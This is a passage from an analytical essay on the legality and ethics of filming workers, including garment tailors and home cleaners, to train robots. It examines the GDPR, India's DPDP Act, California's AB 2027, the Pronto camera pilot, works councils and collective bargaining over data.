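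**The possible consequences.** The workers most fear losing their jobs to robots. It makes more sense to ask what the training as a whole may do to the people it draws on than what one person's footage adds. The owner can argue that a robot trained on 14,000 people would sew just as well without any one tailor's footage, but the same could be said of each of the 14,000, and a project with large effects on all of them would then have no consequences for anyone. No court seems to have decided which reading is right. The tailor also loses control of the recording, because neither she nor the factory can recall copies from buyers whose names they don't know.

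The **safeguards** under Article 6(4) can include encryption and pseudonymisation. Egolab's promised blurring and muting would help, but keeping its log of cameras and factory IDs would count against it. Regulators also accept that separate consent can make up for a change of purpose, but an employee's consent is rarely valid.

Together, these factors make the sale very probably incompatible with the footage's original purpose. Blurring faces does little to change what the workers expected or to reduce the threat to their jobs. CMS writes that anyone who turns operational data into training data must either pass the compatibility test or have a separate legal basis. The owner can't use his legitimate interests as that separate basis, because Article 6(4) exempts only processing based on consent or specific laws from the test.

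The owner and the collector would each have to justify their own use of the video. According to an article on Mondaq, the Board's 2019 guidelines treat disclosing video to a third party as a separate use that needs its own legal basis. When it wrote reports for the factory, the collector would be a processor, a company that handles data on someone else's instructions. CMS notes that a robot manufacturer stops being a processor once it trains models on its customers' data for its own purposes. A collector that built its own dataset from the factory's video would also become a controller.

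### Section 7 of India's DPDP Act

From May 2027, India's DPDP Act will let a company process personal data only with the person's consent or for a use listed in section 7. In this respect the Act is stricter than the GDPR, because it has no compatibility test that would let a company justify a new use by showing that it resembles the old one.

An employer would rely on section 7(i), the ground that covers employment purposes and protecting the employer against loss. Pasi argues that Egolab's productivity reports plausibly protect the employer from loss, but that selling the footage to AI firms does not, because selling workers' data is different from monitoring them. Pasi is probably right but offers little argument, and an employer could raise several objections.

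Handing over the footage in exchange for the reports doesn't serve the purposes of employment just because the reports do. Otherwise a factory could trade its workers' medical files for payroll software, on the ground that payroll is an employment purpose.

The employer could also argue that idle time is a loss, and point to Egolab's 33,000 rupees a day. The Act's examples include corporate espionage and the protection of trade secrets, which involve actual or possible harm to the company by someone. Tailors who chat for an hour don't fit these examples well, so the productivity reports probably belong under "purposes of employment" instead. Selling the footage fits even less well, because it earns the employer money rather than protecting it from a loss. Sending close-up video of a production line to an outside firm may even put trade secrets at risk.

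Egolab's position would be weaker than the factory's because it doesn't employ the tailors and so has no employment purpose of its own. It might turn to section 7(a), which covers data that a person voluntarily provides for a specified purpose, unless she has indicated that she objects. But a tailor who wears a camera because her supervisor insists is hardly providing data voluntarily, and the purposes given to the Pearl workers did not include training robots.

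### The best case for reuse

The case for reuse is much stronger if the employer gives up either the workers' identities or the sale.

An employer can argue that sharing anonymised copies of old footage harms nobody, because it protects workers' privacy as well as deleting the footage would. That argument would be good if the employer finished its reports, blurred the faces, removed the sound, and destroyed the originals and the log of wearers before passing on the clips. But an efficiency report that names a worst worker requires video tied to a known person, and on CMS's strict view, blurred footage isn't anonymous while the raw version exists. Anonymising the footage also uses personal data, so the employer needs a justification for that step. Even after full anonymisation, workers could still object to training a replacement, though not on privacy grounds.

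An employer could also use the footage to train robots for its own factory, without selling it. It might say that workers should expect this, because factory owners have used stopwatches and film to study and redesign manual work for over a century. This use is closer to the original purpose than a sale would be, and no outsider receives the footage. But it is also much easier to tell whose work the robot will take over. A robot trained for the employer's own packing line will do the job of the packers who were filmed, whereas nobody knows whose job a robot will eventually do when a laboratory abroad buys the footage. CMS notes that German employers can easily justify safety sensors where people work beside robots, but that using the same data for training complicates matters. In India, training robots for the employer's own factory has the best chance of counting as a purpose of employment,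 although that description fits poorly if the project is meant to employ fewer people.

The law is most favourable to safety research, such as using video of hands near needles to teach a machine to stop before it injures someone. The GDPR treats scientific research as compatible with the purpose for which the footage was recorded if the controller adopts proper safeguards, including using no more data than it needs. Under Recital 159, research includes privately funded work and technological development. India's DPDP Act exempts research altogether if it follows government standards and nobody uses the data to make decisions about a particular person.

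A collector that sells footage to any customer can't promise that the customer will do research or keep to the safeguards. This weakens the case for calling all robot training research, although recital 159 gives that view some support. In India, a factory that used the footage to rank its workers would probably lose the exemption for that footage. A study of needle injuries needs only a modest number of relevant clips, so it can't justify selling everything the cameras recorded.

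### California's AB 2027

In 2026, Californian legislators considered AB 2027, a bill by Assembly member Chris Ward that would have banned one kind of reuse outright, regardless of whether it was compatible with the original purpose.

According to the versions collected by CalMatters, a nonprofit news organisation that tracks the state's legislation, the bill began in February as a placeholder that made a trivial change to a whistleblower law. Ward added substantive provisions on 16 March and narrowed the bill on 9 April.

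| | 16 March version | 9 April version |
|---|---|---|
| Data covered | "Worker data", including anything that describes how a worker does her job | "Personal information", as defined in California's privacy act |
| Collection | Only what the employer strictly needs for the employment relationship | No limit |
| Training AI to replicate, automate or replace a worker's job | Banned | Banned |
| Giving others the data for such training | Banned | Banned |
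| Deploying AI trained on the data to replace workers | Banned | Allowed |
| Contracts with vendors | Security duties and shared liability | Security duties only |

The state's Labor Commissioner, public prosecutors, and workers or their union could have enforced either version of the law, with a penalty of up to $500 per worker for each violation. A factory that put cameras on 600 workers could have owed $300,000 for a single violation.

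The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the bill, argued that wearable devices let companies analyse workers' physical movements, so people "may be unknowingly training their robot replacements". It also argued that employers can sell the data to brokers and technology companies. Teachers' unions, a musicians' union and the privacy group Oakland Privacy also supported the bill.

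The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, called the restrictions "sweeping and unworkable". It said the bill would expose employers to lawsuits, stop vendors from sharing data needed for litigation, and hold back AI tools that help workers without replacing them. It also wanted independent contractors removed from the bill. Cities and counties objected that public agencies wouldn't know which AI systems they could still use or train, and said they already bargain with their unions over AI.

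The staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection weighed these objections in *AB 2027* (2026). They thought the April amendments had probably dealt with the litigation problem. They defended covering contractors, citing Amazon's delivery drivers, most of whom work for other firms but are monitored by Amazon's AI cameras. They agreed with the Chamber on one important point, writing that replacing a worker always harms her but automating a repetitive task can leave her with more interesting work. They suggested that Ward reconsider the ban on replication and automation.

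This is a fair criticism of the wording, but the distinction is hard to apply to robot training. A developer who buys footage of a tailor sewing pockets usually doesn't know whether a factory will use the robot to relieve her of that task or to dismiss her. If the ban had covered only replacement, almost every developer could have said it intended to help.

The Assembly's labor committee approved AB 2027 by 5 votes to 0, and the privacy committee by 10 to 3. On 6 May, the appropriations committee put the bill on its suspense file, a list of bills that it decides on together because of their cost, and on 14 May it held the bill there. Its staff had warned of potentially significant costs to local governments and cited a forecast of state budget deficits of around $35 billion a year. CalMatters still labels the bill "In Progress" but records no action after 14 May. The two-year session has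 since ended, so supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

### Would AB 2027 have stopped a collector like Egolab?

A garment factory in Los Angeles could accept Egolab's exchange under the April version, and the collector could sell the footage to a robot developer unconnected to the factory.

The factory would probably have broken the law by letting the collector record, because the bill would have banned giving third parties access to a worker's personal information "for the purpose of" training AI to do a worker's job. The owner could say that his purpose was to get an efficiency report. That claim would be hard to believe if he had read a pitch deck about an AI data revolution, but easier to believe if the collector had mentioned only productivity.

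The committee's staff described the bill as banning AI that replaces "the worker's job", but the bill itself said "a worker's job". On the natural reading, it would have covered a robot that threatened any worker's job, including the jobs of people the camera never filmed. It would have applied even if the developer's robot ended up in somebody else's factory.

The collector would also be liable if it counted as a vendor "providing services to an employer under a contract". Egolab's free reports would make it one. A collector that paid the factory for access and offered no service could argue that it wasn't a vendor, so providing free reports would have left Egolab more exposed to liability than paying cash.

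The bill would probably not have stopped the developer from training on footage of the factory's workers. Its literal wording would have barred any employer, including a robotics company, from training AI on any worker's personal information, but a court would probably read the clause as covering only the employer's own workers. The March version would at least have stopped the factory from later deploying robots trained on such footage.

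The biggest gap came from the April change to "personal information". California's definition excludes deidentified data, meaning data that a company can't reasonably link to a person and has promised not to re-identify. A collector that blurred faces and removed worker IDs before any footage left the factory could have argued that the bill didn't apply. The March definition would still have covered the footage, since video of a tailor's hands describes how she does her job.

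In another respect the bill went surprisingly far, because it had no exception for consent. It defined employers to include anyone who controls access to work, and workers to include contractors. A company that paid people to cook in a staged Californian kitchen, then sold the video to train a robot cook, could have broken the law even if everyone on camera had understood and approved. This is a stronger objection than most of the Chamber's. A better draft would have exempted recordings that people knowingly make for training, and kept the ban for footage that employers take of people doing their ordinary jobs.

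Without AB 2027, a Californian tailor has to rely mainly on the state's privacy act. It lets a larger business use her information only as far as reasonably necessary for the purpose for which the business collected it, or for another disclosed purpose compatible with the context. If a factory breaks this rule by selling its supervision footage, she can't sue over the breach and has to persuade the state's privacy agency or attorney general to act.

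## Recording domestic work in private homes

One employer controls a factory where a tailor is filmed, but a cleaner works in someone else's home, where several people often live. If she wears a camera, it records her hands, the householder's rooms and anyone who walks past. The cleaner, the householder or anyone else recorded may object even when the others agree. In May 2026 an Indian cleaning company faced a public row over such recordings, although it had asked its customers' permission before every booking.

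### Pronto's cameras

Pronto, based in Bengaluru, sends cleaners at short notice to people who book through its app. Anjali Sardana founded it in April 2025, and by May 2026 it had about 6,500 workers and 26,000 bookings a day, according to Business Today. Lachy Groom, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, had just led a $20 million investment in Pronto.

On 22 May the news site Entrackr reported on a memo by Glade Brook Capital, another Pronto investor. The memo described Pronto as a way to organise India's informal labour and generate data for training robots (Rai 2026, *Pronto admits to recording household tasks for AI training after backlash*). It also referred to Pronto's work with "leading physical AI labs" in the present tense.

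In a blog post dated the same day, Pronto (2026) defended the recordings. It said that customers could choose to have a job recorded, paid extra for it, and had to choose again before each booking. The cleaner wore a small camera that faced outwards at her work. Software blurred faces and other identifying details, only the customer could watch the video, and Pronto deleted it within 48 hours. The company added that cleaners in the programme were earning more and that it had no plans to extend the recordings to most of its customers.

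Pronto said on X that the pilot reached 0.1% of customers, but it told ETtech, the technology section of India's *Economic Times*, that the share was below 0.01%. If those customers book as often as everyone else, the pilot recorded either 26 jobs a day or fewer than three. Pronto also told ETtech that it had no AI laboratory as a partner, which contradicts the memo. The denial may be true, since investors' memos often describe plans as achievements. But then it is unclear who was paying for the data that, according to the blog post, the cleaners were earning money from.

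The promise to delete everything within 48 hours is also hard to reconcile with the company's stated hope that this work would become a "foundational data layer" for robots. Pronto may be keeping data derived from the footage. According to an article on muddhadeshka, an obscure site, Pronto confirmed keeping "derived datasets" that track the positions of body joints and hands. The article looks like an automated rewrite of a newspaper story, so this is weak evidence, but it would fit the blog post, where the promise to delete covered only the footage. In that case, the deletion mainly protects the customer, because Pronto deletes the pictures of the kitchen but keeps the record of how the cleaner moves.

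That record would be worth much less without the video, because robot developers usually train on the two together, so a company that wanted to sell training data would have a commercial reason to keep both.

Pronto's two main rivals quickly distanced themselves from recording in homes. Abhiraj Singh Bhal, the head of Urban Company, wrote that his firm did not record in customers' homes and did not intend to. Aayush Agarwal, the founder of Snabbit, said his company had never done so, though AI firms had approached it. According to ET, Snabbit ran a trial with the collector Human Archive in April but took it no further. The trial was held in a training centre, which is consistent with Agarwal's statement.

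### What the Software Freedom Law Center objected to

*The unspoken cost of advancing Physical AI*, by the Indian digital rights group SFLC.in (Software Freedom Law Center), is the most detailed criticism of the pilot. The group's main complaint is that Pronto asks the customer for permission but leaves it unclear what choice the cleaner has. It doubts that Pronto told the cleaners how their data might be used or gave them a real way to withdraw, and adds that a gig worker may accept the camera to keep getting jobs. Pasi similarly calls the worker "largely absent from the consent architecture".

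Pronto does not seem to have answered SFLC.in directly. Its earlier blog post describes in detail how a customer opts in, but covers nothing about the cleaners except their earnings. Pronto could settle the matter by publishing how it asks a cleaner for consent and what happens if she declines.

SFLC.in also argues that a customer who agrees to a recording because she fears theft has not agreed to its use for training robots. That is correct under the principle of purpose limitation, but whether it applies to Pronto depends on what the app told customers when they booked. According to the blog post, many of them opted in for reassurance. If the booking screen gave reassurance as the only reason for recording, the customers' consent was as defective as the cleaners'.

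SFLC.in's case is weaker on two other points. The group writes that the workers appear to receive nothing for the data, but Pronto's post claims they earn more, and muddhadeshka also reports extra pay, though neither gives an amount. SFLC.in is sceptical of face blurring, partly because room layouts, family photographs and voices can still identify a household. Muddhadeshka reports that the cameras recorded no sound, which would remove the risk from voices but not from room layouts or photographs.

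The group's remaining question is why a company would test recording if it never meant to offer it widely. Pronto's promise rules out only "the majority" of customers. At 26,000 bookings a day, Pronto could record more than 12,000 of them and still keep that promise.

### Human Archive and the ministry's inquiries

Human Archive supplies the recording equipment and its partners do the cleaning, so the householder may never deal with Human Archive. The equipment can include touch-sensing gloves, wrist cameras, and motion sensors on the arms and chest, according to the anonymous *Inside Human Archive* (2026). Co-founder Rushil Agarwal says faces are rarely visible because of the camera angle, and the company says it removes any identities that are recorded. Agarwal also says he discussed the idea with Sardana in January 2026 and she laughed at him, according to *‘Laughed at me, called me stupid’*.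 Pronto's own blog post, by contrast, dates Pronto's interest to its founding.

Within days of the Entrackr report, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology was looking into home recording. Sources told ET that it had taken note of recent developments, particularly Pronto's pilot. The evidence for a separate inquiry into Human Archive is weaker. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that republishes news, describes an examination of start-ups that record home-service workers, and mentions Human Archive because it had just raised $8.2 million. The OECD's *India Probes AI Data Collection Practices Amid Privacy Concerns* (2026) describes an investigation into Human Archive itself, but that page is an AI-generated summary of press reports, which the OECD does not present as its own view. The press reports may well describe a single inquiry.

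The ministry's examination of Pronto seems to have produced no result. In late August, Pasi wrote that it was still under way. The ministry also had little to enforce, because the DPDP Act's consent rules had not yet taken effect.

Similar offers have appeared in the United States, where householders get a free service in exchange for allowing the recording. Jones (2026) reported in *This AI startup is offering New Yorkers free house cleaning* that in June 2026 the start-up Shift was cleaning New Yorkers' homes for free if they let its cleaners film the work for AI laboratories and robotics companies. In October, HUMXN (2026) announced that it would pay for plumbing, electrical work and carpet cleaning in Minneapolis, Chicago and Miami.

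These offers reward the person who opens the door, which gives her a reason to agree on behalf of a husband, lodger or plumber who gets nothing. Collecting this data in Chicago is also risky, because a company that measures a plumber's hands from the video probably comes under the Illinois biometric law.

### The customer agrees and the cleaner refuses

Suppose a customer asks for a recording and the cleaner who gets the job doesn't want to wear the camera. The customer can give permission to record his own kitchen, but he can't consent to the use of her personal data. The company would need a separate legal basis for recording her under the GDPR, and the same will be true under the DPDP Act. If she is an employee, an Indian company could argue that recording her to reassure the customer serves a purpose of employment, but it would struggle to argue this for robot training. If she is a gig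 worker, as SFLC.in assumes, the company would probably need her consent for both uses.

Her refusal should therefore prevail over his agreement. Respecting it would also do less harm, since the customer would lose only a video, while overriding it would take away her control of a recording, perhaps permanently.

A customer who says he is entitled to know what happens in his home while he is out has a fair argument for some kind of security, such as a visible camera at the front door. That argument doesn't entitle him to have the worker's labor turned into a dataset.

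A cleaner's right to refuse recording does little for her if she suffers for using it. According to muddhadeshka, Sardana said that customers in the pilot worried that something might get stolen or broken. A cleaner who refuses a camera meant to catch thieves may be suspected of stealing. She could also lose bookings. Pronto can easily find volunteers for a few recorded jobs a day, but if customers asked for recording in half of all bookings, a cleaner who always refused could not take half the work.

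Pronto could keep customers from learning which cleaners had refused to be recorded by asking its cleaners in advance and offering recorded jobs only to those who agreed. It would also have to make sure that the cleaners who refused got as much work as before.

### The cleaner agrees and a child walks in

Even if the customer and the cleaner have both agreed to the recording, someone else, such as a child, may walk into the kitchen. The cleaner's agreement does not cover that person. The customer can consent for his own children, but not for his wife, his elderly father or a neighbour's child who has come to play.

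The DPDP Act treats everyone under 18 as a child and will require a parent's verifiable consent before a company uses a child's personal data. The GDPR has no such general rule for children on video, but its preamble calls for specific protection for children. The Court of Justice's ruling on the Stockholm ticket inspectors also means that a company must inform people when a worn camera starts filming them. A company can't usefully explain robot training to a five-year-old at that moment, so it has to inform the household before the cleaner arrives.

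Human Archive's point about the camera angle doesn't work well for small children. A head camera pointed down at a worker's hands mostly misses the faces of standing adults, but it may capture a toddler's face, which is about as high as a kitchen worktop.

If the camera has a pause button, the cleaner is the best person to deal with the interruption. She needs to know that she may press it and won't lose money by doing so. If the company pays only for usable footage, she has a reason to keep filming and leave the problem to the blurring software. Many of Pronto's customers apparently opted in because they were going out, which makes such encounters rarer, but children or other relatives may still be at home.

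The customer also receives the recording. Blurring faces hides little from someone who lives with the people recorded, so a husband could order a recorded cleaning to see what his wife did that afternoon. A company could reduce this risk by requiring every adult in the household to approve the recording in the app, though customers would find that inconvenient.

### A freelancer films chores in a shared flat

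In Chennai, a 25-year-old named Sriramyachandra earns 250 rupees an hour by filming her own housework, according to Business Report (2026). Her equipment plays a "hands not detected" warning when she records badly. Shao reports that Memories.ai has also opened a platform for gig workers who make first-person videos. These people have no employer who could press them to agree. But if one of them lived in Berlin with two flatmates, the phone strapped to her head while she washed up could also record them as they came and went in the kitchen.

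The GDPR exempts a person who uses data in the course of a "purely personal or household activity". Without this exemption, everyone with an address book or a holiday video would have the duties of a controller. A person who records herself washing dishes at home might therefore think that privacy law doesn't apply to her.

The Court of Justice has kept the exemption narrow. František Ryneš, a Czech householder, put a camera on his house after unknown people had repeatedly attacked his family and broken the windows. It filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. When someone later shot out a window with a catapult, the recording helped the police identify two suspects. One of them complained, and the Czech data protection office found that Ryneš had broken the law. In *Ryneš* (2014), decided under the directive that preceded the GDPR, the Court held that a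 camera covering even part of a public space is not a purely household activity. It added that a householder's legitimate interest in protecting his property and family counts under the law, so losing the exemption did not make his camera unlawful.

The freelancer would almost certainly fall outside the exemption, even if *Ryneš* doesn't affect her because her phone films only the flat. The exemption covers "purely" personal or household activities, which the GDPR's preamble describes as having no connection to a professional or commercial activity. She is filming for money on behalf of a company that sells the footage.

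The company can't use the exemption either, and it probably bears most of the responsibility. A 2018 case concerned Jehovah's Witnesses who took notes on the people they visited at home. The Court held that a religious community can be a joint controller with its preaching members, even if it never sees their notes, because it organises and encourages the preaching. The company is more closely involved, since it chooses the equipment, sets the tasks and receives the video.

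The collector therefore needs a legal basis for filming the flatmates. It could ask for their consent or argue that its legitimate interests outweigh theirs, but that argument would be difficult to make because people expect more privacy at home than almost anywhere else. It would do better to have the freelancer film when she is alone and to cut any scene in which someone else appears. Even then, the footage may show the flatmates' letters or medicine, so she should tell them about the work.

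India's DPDP Act exempts data that an individual uses for "any personal or domestic purpose". Selling training footage is a commercial purpose, even if the footage shows domestic work such as washing up. A collector might argue otherwise because the Act omits the GDPR's "purely", but the exemption still depends on the purpose for which someone uses the data.

### Why labour law often stops at the front door

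A machinist who objects to a camera can sometimes use labour law instead of privacy law, but domestic workers often can't. The National Labor Relations Act, which protects union activity in the United States, excludes people in the domestic service of a family at its home. The EU's main workplace safety directive, from 1989, excludes "domestic servants".

Lawmakers' two usual reasons for leaving domestic workers out of labour law have been that the law was written for businesses with many workers and that they were reluctant to send inspectors into private houses. The second reason looks odd when the work is filmed, because the householder's privacy keeps out an inspector who could check the cleaner's working conditions, but a data collector may film the same rooms if the householder agrees. The International Labour Organization's 2011 convention on domestic workers requires governments to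 set out when inspectors may enter a home, with due respect for privacy. India has not ratified it.

India's new labour codes don't close the gap either. *Invisible and Unprotected* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) explains that they count domestic workers as wage workers but do not define homes as workplaces. India Development Review's *Counted, yet excluded* (2026) concludes that this keeps domestic workers from getting welfare and other protections. The Industrial Relations Code also excludes domestic service from its definition of an industry. A cleaner employed directly by a family therefore can't use the arguments about notice and hazardous equipment that a garment worker can.

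Companies like Pronto could improve a domestic worker's position. *India's domestic workers go online as instant services boom* (Srivastava and Kumar, 2026) describes a growing number of start-ups trying to bring structure to this unregulated work, and Pronto says it exists to do the same. If such a company hires a cleaner as an employee, labour law can reach her employer more easily than it could reach a family. If the company treats her as a gig worker, she may qualify for welfare schemes under the Code on Social Security, but that gives her little say over whether she has to wear a camera.

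Data protection law does not exclude domestic workers, so it may be the only law a cleaner can use against a collector. It helps her less against the householder. In India, a family that films its cleaner with its own indoor camera and shows nobody the recording can plausibly claim the domestic exemption. The claim is more doubtful in Europe, and the French regulator tells people who employ home helps or childminders to inform them of any cameras.

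## Decisions that workers make collectively

A worker who uses data protection law to refuse a camera decides only for herself, as does one who agrees to wear it. But a tailor's footage may help build a machine that competes with every other tailor, including those who refused, and when one tailor refuses, the developer can record another. Astha Kapoor, who wants workers to have collective rights over the footage, told Scroll that without "collective community muscle" workers are doing work meant to make them redundant.

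### Why one tailor's agreement costs the others

Economists call harm that a deal does to outsiders a negative externality. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) analyses this problem in the sale of personal data. In its simplest example, a platform buys data from two users so alike that one person's data reveal almost everything about the other. The information is worth 1 per user to the platform. The first user values her privacy at 0.5, so she sells. That sale exposes the second user, who then has little privacy left to protect and will sell her own data for almost nothing. Her sale exposes the first user in the same way, so the platform can buy both users' data for a price near zero.

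In the model, the lowest price a user will accept is

price = v × (information the platform has about her if she sells − information it has if she refuses),

where v is the value she puts on privacy. The price covers only what her own sale adds. Suppose the second user's v is 3. The two sales are worth 2 to the platform and cost the users 3.5, so they destroy 1.5 in value, and the users receive almost no payment.

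A robot developer wants the tailor's skill more than facts about her, but the incentives can work the same way. Suppose 1,000 tailors can each sell 40 hours of footage for 8,000 rupees, and each sale brings a sewing robot slightly closer, which lowers every tailor's expected future wages by 20 rupees. The 20 rupees is an invented figure. The 8,000 rupees assumes 200 rupees an hour, the rate most vendors in the Bengaluru market ended up with. The table shows what one tailor gains or loses, in rupees.

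| | The other 999 refuse | The other 999 sell |
|---|---|---|
| She refuses | 0 | −19,980 |
| She sells | +7,980 | −12,000 |

A tailor who sells her footage for 8,000 rupees is 7,980 rupees better off, whatever the others do. But if all 1,000 tailors sell, each ends up 12,000 rupees worse off than if nobody had sold. The collector pays 8 million rupees in total for footage that costs the tailors 20 million. A tailor deciding alone would accept any price above 20 rupees, while a union bargaining for all of them would refuse anything below 20,000 each.

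Better consent forms don't help here. Every tailor could read the table, understand it perfectly and still sell.

### Where the argument is weak

The example assumes that one tailor's footage helps automate another tailor's job. Nvidia's results support this for tasks such as rolling a shirt. The evidence is weaker for sewing, which depends on the finger movements that Yuan and colleagues' models were slow to learn. Several Pearl Global workers doubt that a robot will ever stitch a coat properly. Kapoor, who warned of a bubble among AI investors, also doubts that robots will take over India's textile industry.

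Even if the robot is capable, each sale might cost each tailor less than 20 rupees. The robot would have to be cheaper than a tailor who earns 18,500 rupees a month, and cheaper clothes might increase demand enough to save some jobs. Nobody has a good estimate of the loss per sale. If it were 5 rupees instead of 20, each tailor would be 3,000 rupees better off when everyone sold, and there would be no case for stopping a tailor from selling.

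The example also leaves out everyone except the tailors. If the robot is worth 100 million rupees to developers and people who buy clothes, society gains from building it even though the tailors lose 20 million. The externality argument then gives the tailors a reason to bargain for a share of the gains, but it does little to justify banning the recordings.

Acemoglu and colleagues modelled privacy rather than jobs, and one of their remedies doesn't work for robots. They propose that an intermediary transform each user's data to remove whatever reveals information about other people. But a robot developer pays for what tailors' movements have in common, so removing it would make the footage worthless. Their finding that competition between platforms doesn't fix low data prices probably does apply to robots, because a second collector seems unlikely to make a tailor take her neighbours' losses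 into account.

The most serious difficulty is that even a whole factory is too small a group for its refusal to change much. Forty hours is about one part in 180,000 of the video that TwelveLabs' American customer, mentioned by 조, wants analysed each year, so one tailor's refusal changes almost nothing. A union of 1,000 tailors in Gurugram faces the same choice as the woman in the table, except that the others deciding are tailors in Dhaka and Karur rather than her colleagues. If the union can't persuade them to refuse as well, its best strategy may be to sell at a higher price.

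### Viljoen's relational theory

A higher price would not address the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen's concern. In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), she argues that companies collect data mainly to learn how people resemble one another, and then apply what they learn to everyone who shares the relevant features. Data law concentrates on the relation between a person and the company that collects her data, which Viljoen calls vertical, and neglects the horizontal relations between that person and everyone like her.

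Many reformers want to give people either property rights in their data, so they can charge for it, or stronger personal control over it. Viljoen objects to both approaches because a person who sells or withholds her own data cannot represent the interests of a population. On this view, paying each tailor 20,000 rupees would cover her loss but still leave the decision to individual sellers and a collector. Viljoen wants democratic institutions that can weigh the competing interests. She also thinks data collection is often wrongful because it creates or deepens inequality, even when it violates nobody's privacy. This account fits the garment workers' complaint better than the GDPR does.

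Viljoen's theory gives only limited support to a tailors' veto, because a tailors' union represents just one of the groups with an interest in the footage. Others include disabled people who could use a household robot, shoppers, and the workers who would build the robots. Her argument therefore points towards public rules on what collectors may gather and for what purpose, with unions as one of several groups that have a say. Kapoor's call for collective rights also leaves open which group would hold them, since "workers as a collective" could mean the workers in a factory, a trade or a country.

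### German works councils

German employees can elect a works council in any private workplace with at least five permanent staff. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, the employer needs the council's agreement to introduce or use technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. German courts apply this to any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so head cameras count. If the two sides can't agree, the decision goes to a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. An employer that hands out the cameras without an agreement risks a court order to stop.

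The council's power over cameras is much stronger than individual consent. It can agree to the cameras on condition that nobody passes the footage to a robot developer, so no employee has to confront a supervisor alone. The council cannot stop the employer from buying robots, but the employer must inform and consult it about new technology and normally has to negotiate a compensation plan if large job losses follow.

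It is less clear whether section 87 gives the council a say over old recordings once the employer has removed everything that identifies a worker. The provision exists to protect employees from technical monitoring, and an employer could argue that keeping anonymised recordings is not monitoring. A council would do better to settle the question before recording begins.

A works council can't sign away employees' GDPR protection. In C-65/23, a German company moved staff data to its American parent to test new personnel software. A works agreement allowed the transfer of certain details, such as names and work telephone numbers, but the company also sent salaries, home addresses and tax numbers. An employee who chaired the works council sued. The Court of Justice ruled in December 2024 that a works agreement on employees' data must satisfy the GDPR's general rules, including legal basis and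 necessity, and that courts may fully review whether it does. Germany's Federal Labour Court awarded him €200 in May 2025 for losing control over his data.

An employer would therefore still have to show a legal basis for selling supervision footage, even if its works council approved the sale. The ruling protects workers from a weak or compliant council, although €200 is little deterrent to an employer.

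Employers' associations want to speed up decisions that need a works council's agreement, while the metalworkers' union IG Metall wants to strengthen the councils, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *IG Metall* (2026). Some delay is useful when the decision is about head cameras, because a trial can be short. Egolab's trial near Delhi ended within about two weeks, less time than most councils would need to find an expert.

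### Bargaining and notice in the United States and India

American law gives workers a right to bargain over cameras, but only through a union. In *Colgate-Palmolive* (1997), the company had installed hidden cameras in its Indiana plant, including one in a restroom, without telling the union. The National Labor Relations Board ruled that the use of hidden cameras is a mandatory subject of bargaining. The Board compared them to drug tests and lie detectors, which also affect employees' privacy and job security, and rejected the idea that an owner may decide alone to use them.

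The reasoning should apply to a worn camera, which intrudes more than most hidden ones. But the employer only has to bargain in good faith. If the talks reach a genuine deadlock, it can usually impose its final offer, and the union's remaining option is to strike. An employer might also accept a duty to bargain over the filming but claim that selling the footage is a purely commercial decision. The union's best answer is that the sale affects its members' job security, which was one of the Board's reasons for requiring bargaining.

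India's Industrial Relations Code requires only 21 days' notice of certain changes, including an improvement of "plant or technique" likely to lead to job losses. An employer would say that a camera isn't such an improvement and that any robot is years away. Workers could reply that the purpose of the recording is to make that robot possible, but that would be a novel argument.

If the notice rule did apply, an employer could not start a trial like Egolab's without warning its staff. During the 21 days, the workers could raise an industrial dispute and would have time to prepare a strike, for which the code requires 14 days' notice. Without advance warning of the filming, a lawful strike could hardly begin before a two-week trial was over. The Pearl Global workers stopped work without waiting, but the deal that brought them back concerned their wages, not the cameras.

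### The EU Platform Work Directive

The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive in 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers people who get their work through digital platforms that use automated systems to monitor or make decisions about them. It bans platforms from processing data about private conversations and from collecting data while a person isn't working or offering to work. Platforms must also explain their automated systems to workers' representatives and consult employees' representatives before introducing or substantially changing those systems.

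Until then, EU data law had given such rights almost entirely to individuals. Gaudio and Nogarede (2025), in *Worker Data Rights under the GDPR and Beyond*, welcome the change but point out that platform workers now have stronger data rights than ordinary employees. The directive doesn't cover a tailor in a Portuguese factory, but it might cover a Berliner who films her own chores through an app, if software checks her recordings and decides whether she gets paid. If she is self-employed, her representatives would have rights to information but not to consultation.

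Gaudio and Nogarede also examined how ten EU countries enforce existing data rights at work, and found enforcement weak in all of them. Article 80 of the GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit body to complain on their behalf, and lets member states allow such bodies to act without that authorisation. Workers' organisations have barely used the article, and none of the ten countries has fully implemented it. Gaudio and Nogarede want the EU to make the whole article compulsory, so that a union could complain about head cameras without first finding a machinist willing to be named in the complaint.

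### The Watertown strike of 1911

Workers fought over the recording of their movements long before anyone used such recordings to train robots. Frederick Taylor, an American engineer, had taught managers to time each step of a job with a stopwatch and set the pace and pay from the results. In August 1911, the US Army tried this on the moulders at its Watertown Arsenal in Massachusetts, who made sand moulds for casting metal. The arsenal dismissed one moulder, Joseph Cooney, for refusing to let an expert time him. His colleagues walked out, calling the method "un-American in principle". They went back after a week, when the army promised an investigation.

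The moulders understood that a time taken from one man could set the pace for everyone who did the same job, so a fast worker who agreed to be timed was also deciding for the slower ones. By refusing together, they took that decision away from individual workers.

Their strike alone did not end the stopwatch studies. A House committee questioned Taylor at length, the unions kept lobbying, and in 1915 Congress barred the army from spending money on stopwatch studies or bonus pay. Congress renewed such bans until 1949, but they applied only to government work, and time study spread through private industry in the same decades. The moulders had an unusual advantage because Congress controlled their employer's budget. Garment workers near Delhi would have to persuade a legislature to regulate private companies, which is much harder.

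### The video game agreement of 2025

Motion-capture performers for video games do work much closer to that of a camera wearer. They wear suits covered with markers while software records their movements as numbers. In July 2024, their American union, SAG-AFTRA, called a strike against major game companies, mainly over AI. The union objected that the companies' offer would protect performers only if people could recognise them in the result. A stunt performer playing a zombie would have counted as a source of data, much as a collector might regard a worker who can't be identified from a recording of their hands.

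The strike lasted almost eleven months, and in July 2025 about 95% of voting members approved a new agreement. Companies must now tell performers how they intend to use a digital replica and get their consent. Performers can also suspend their consent to the creation of new material during a strike, which stops a company from replacing strikers with their own replicas. A garment workers' union could ask for a similar clause to keep a collector from using existing footage during a strike.

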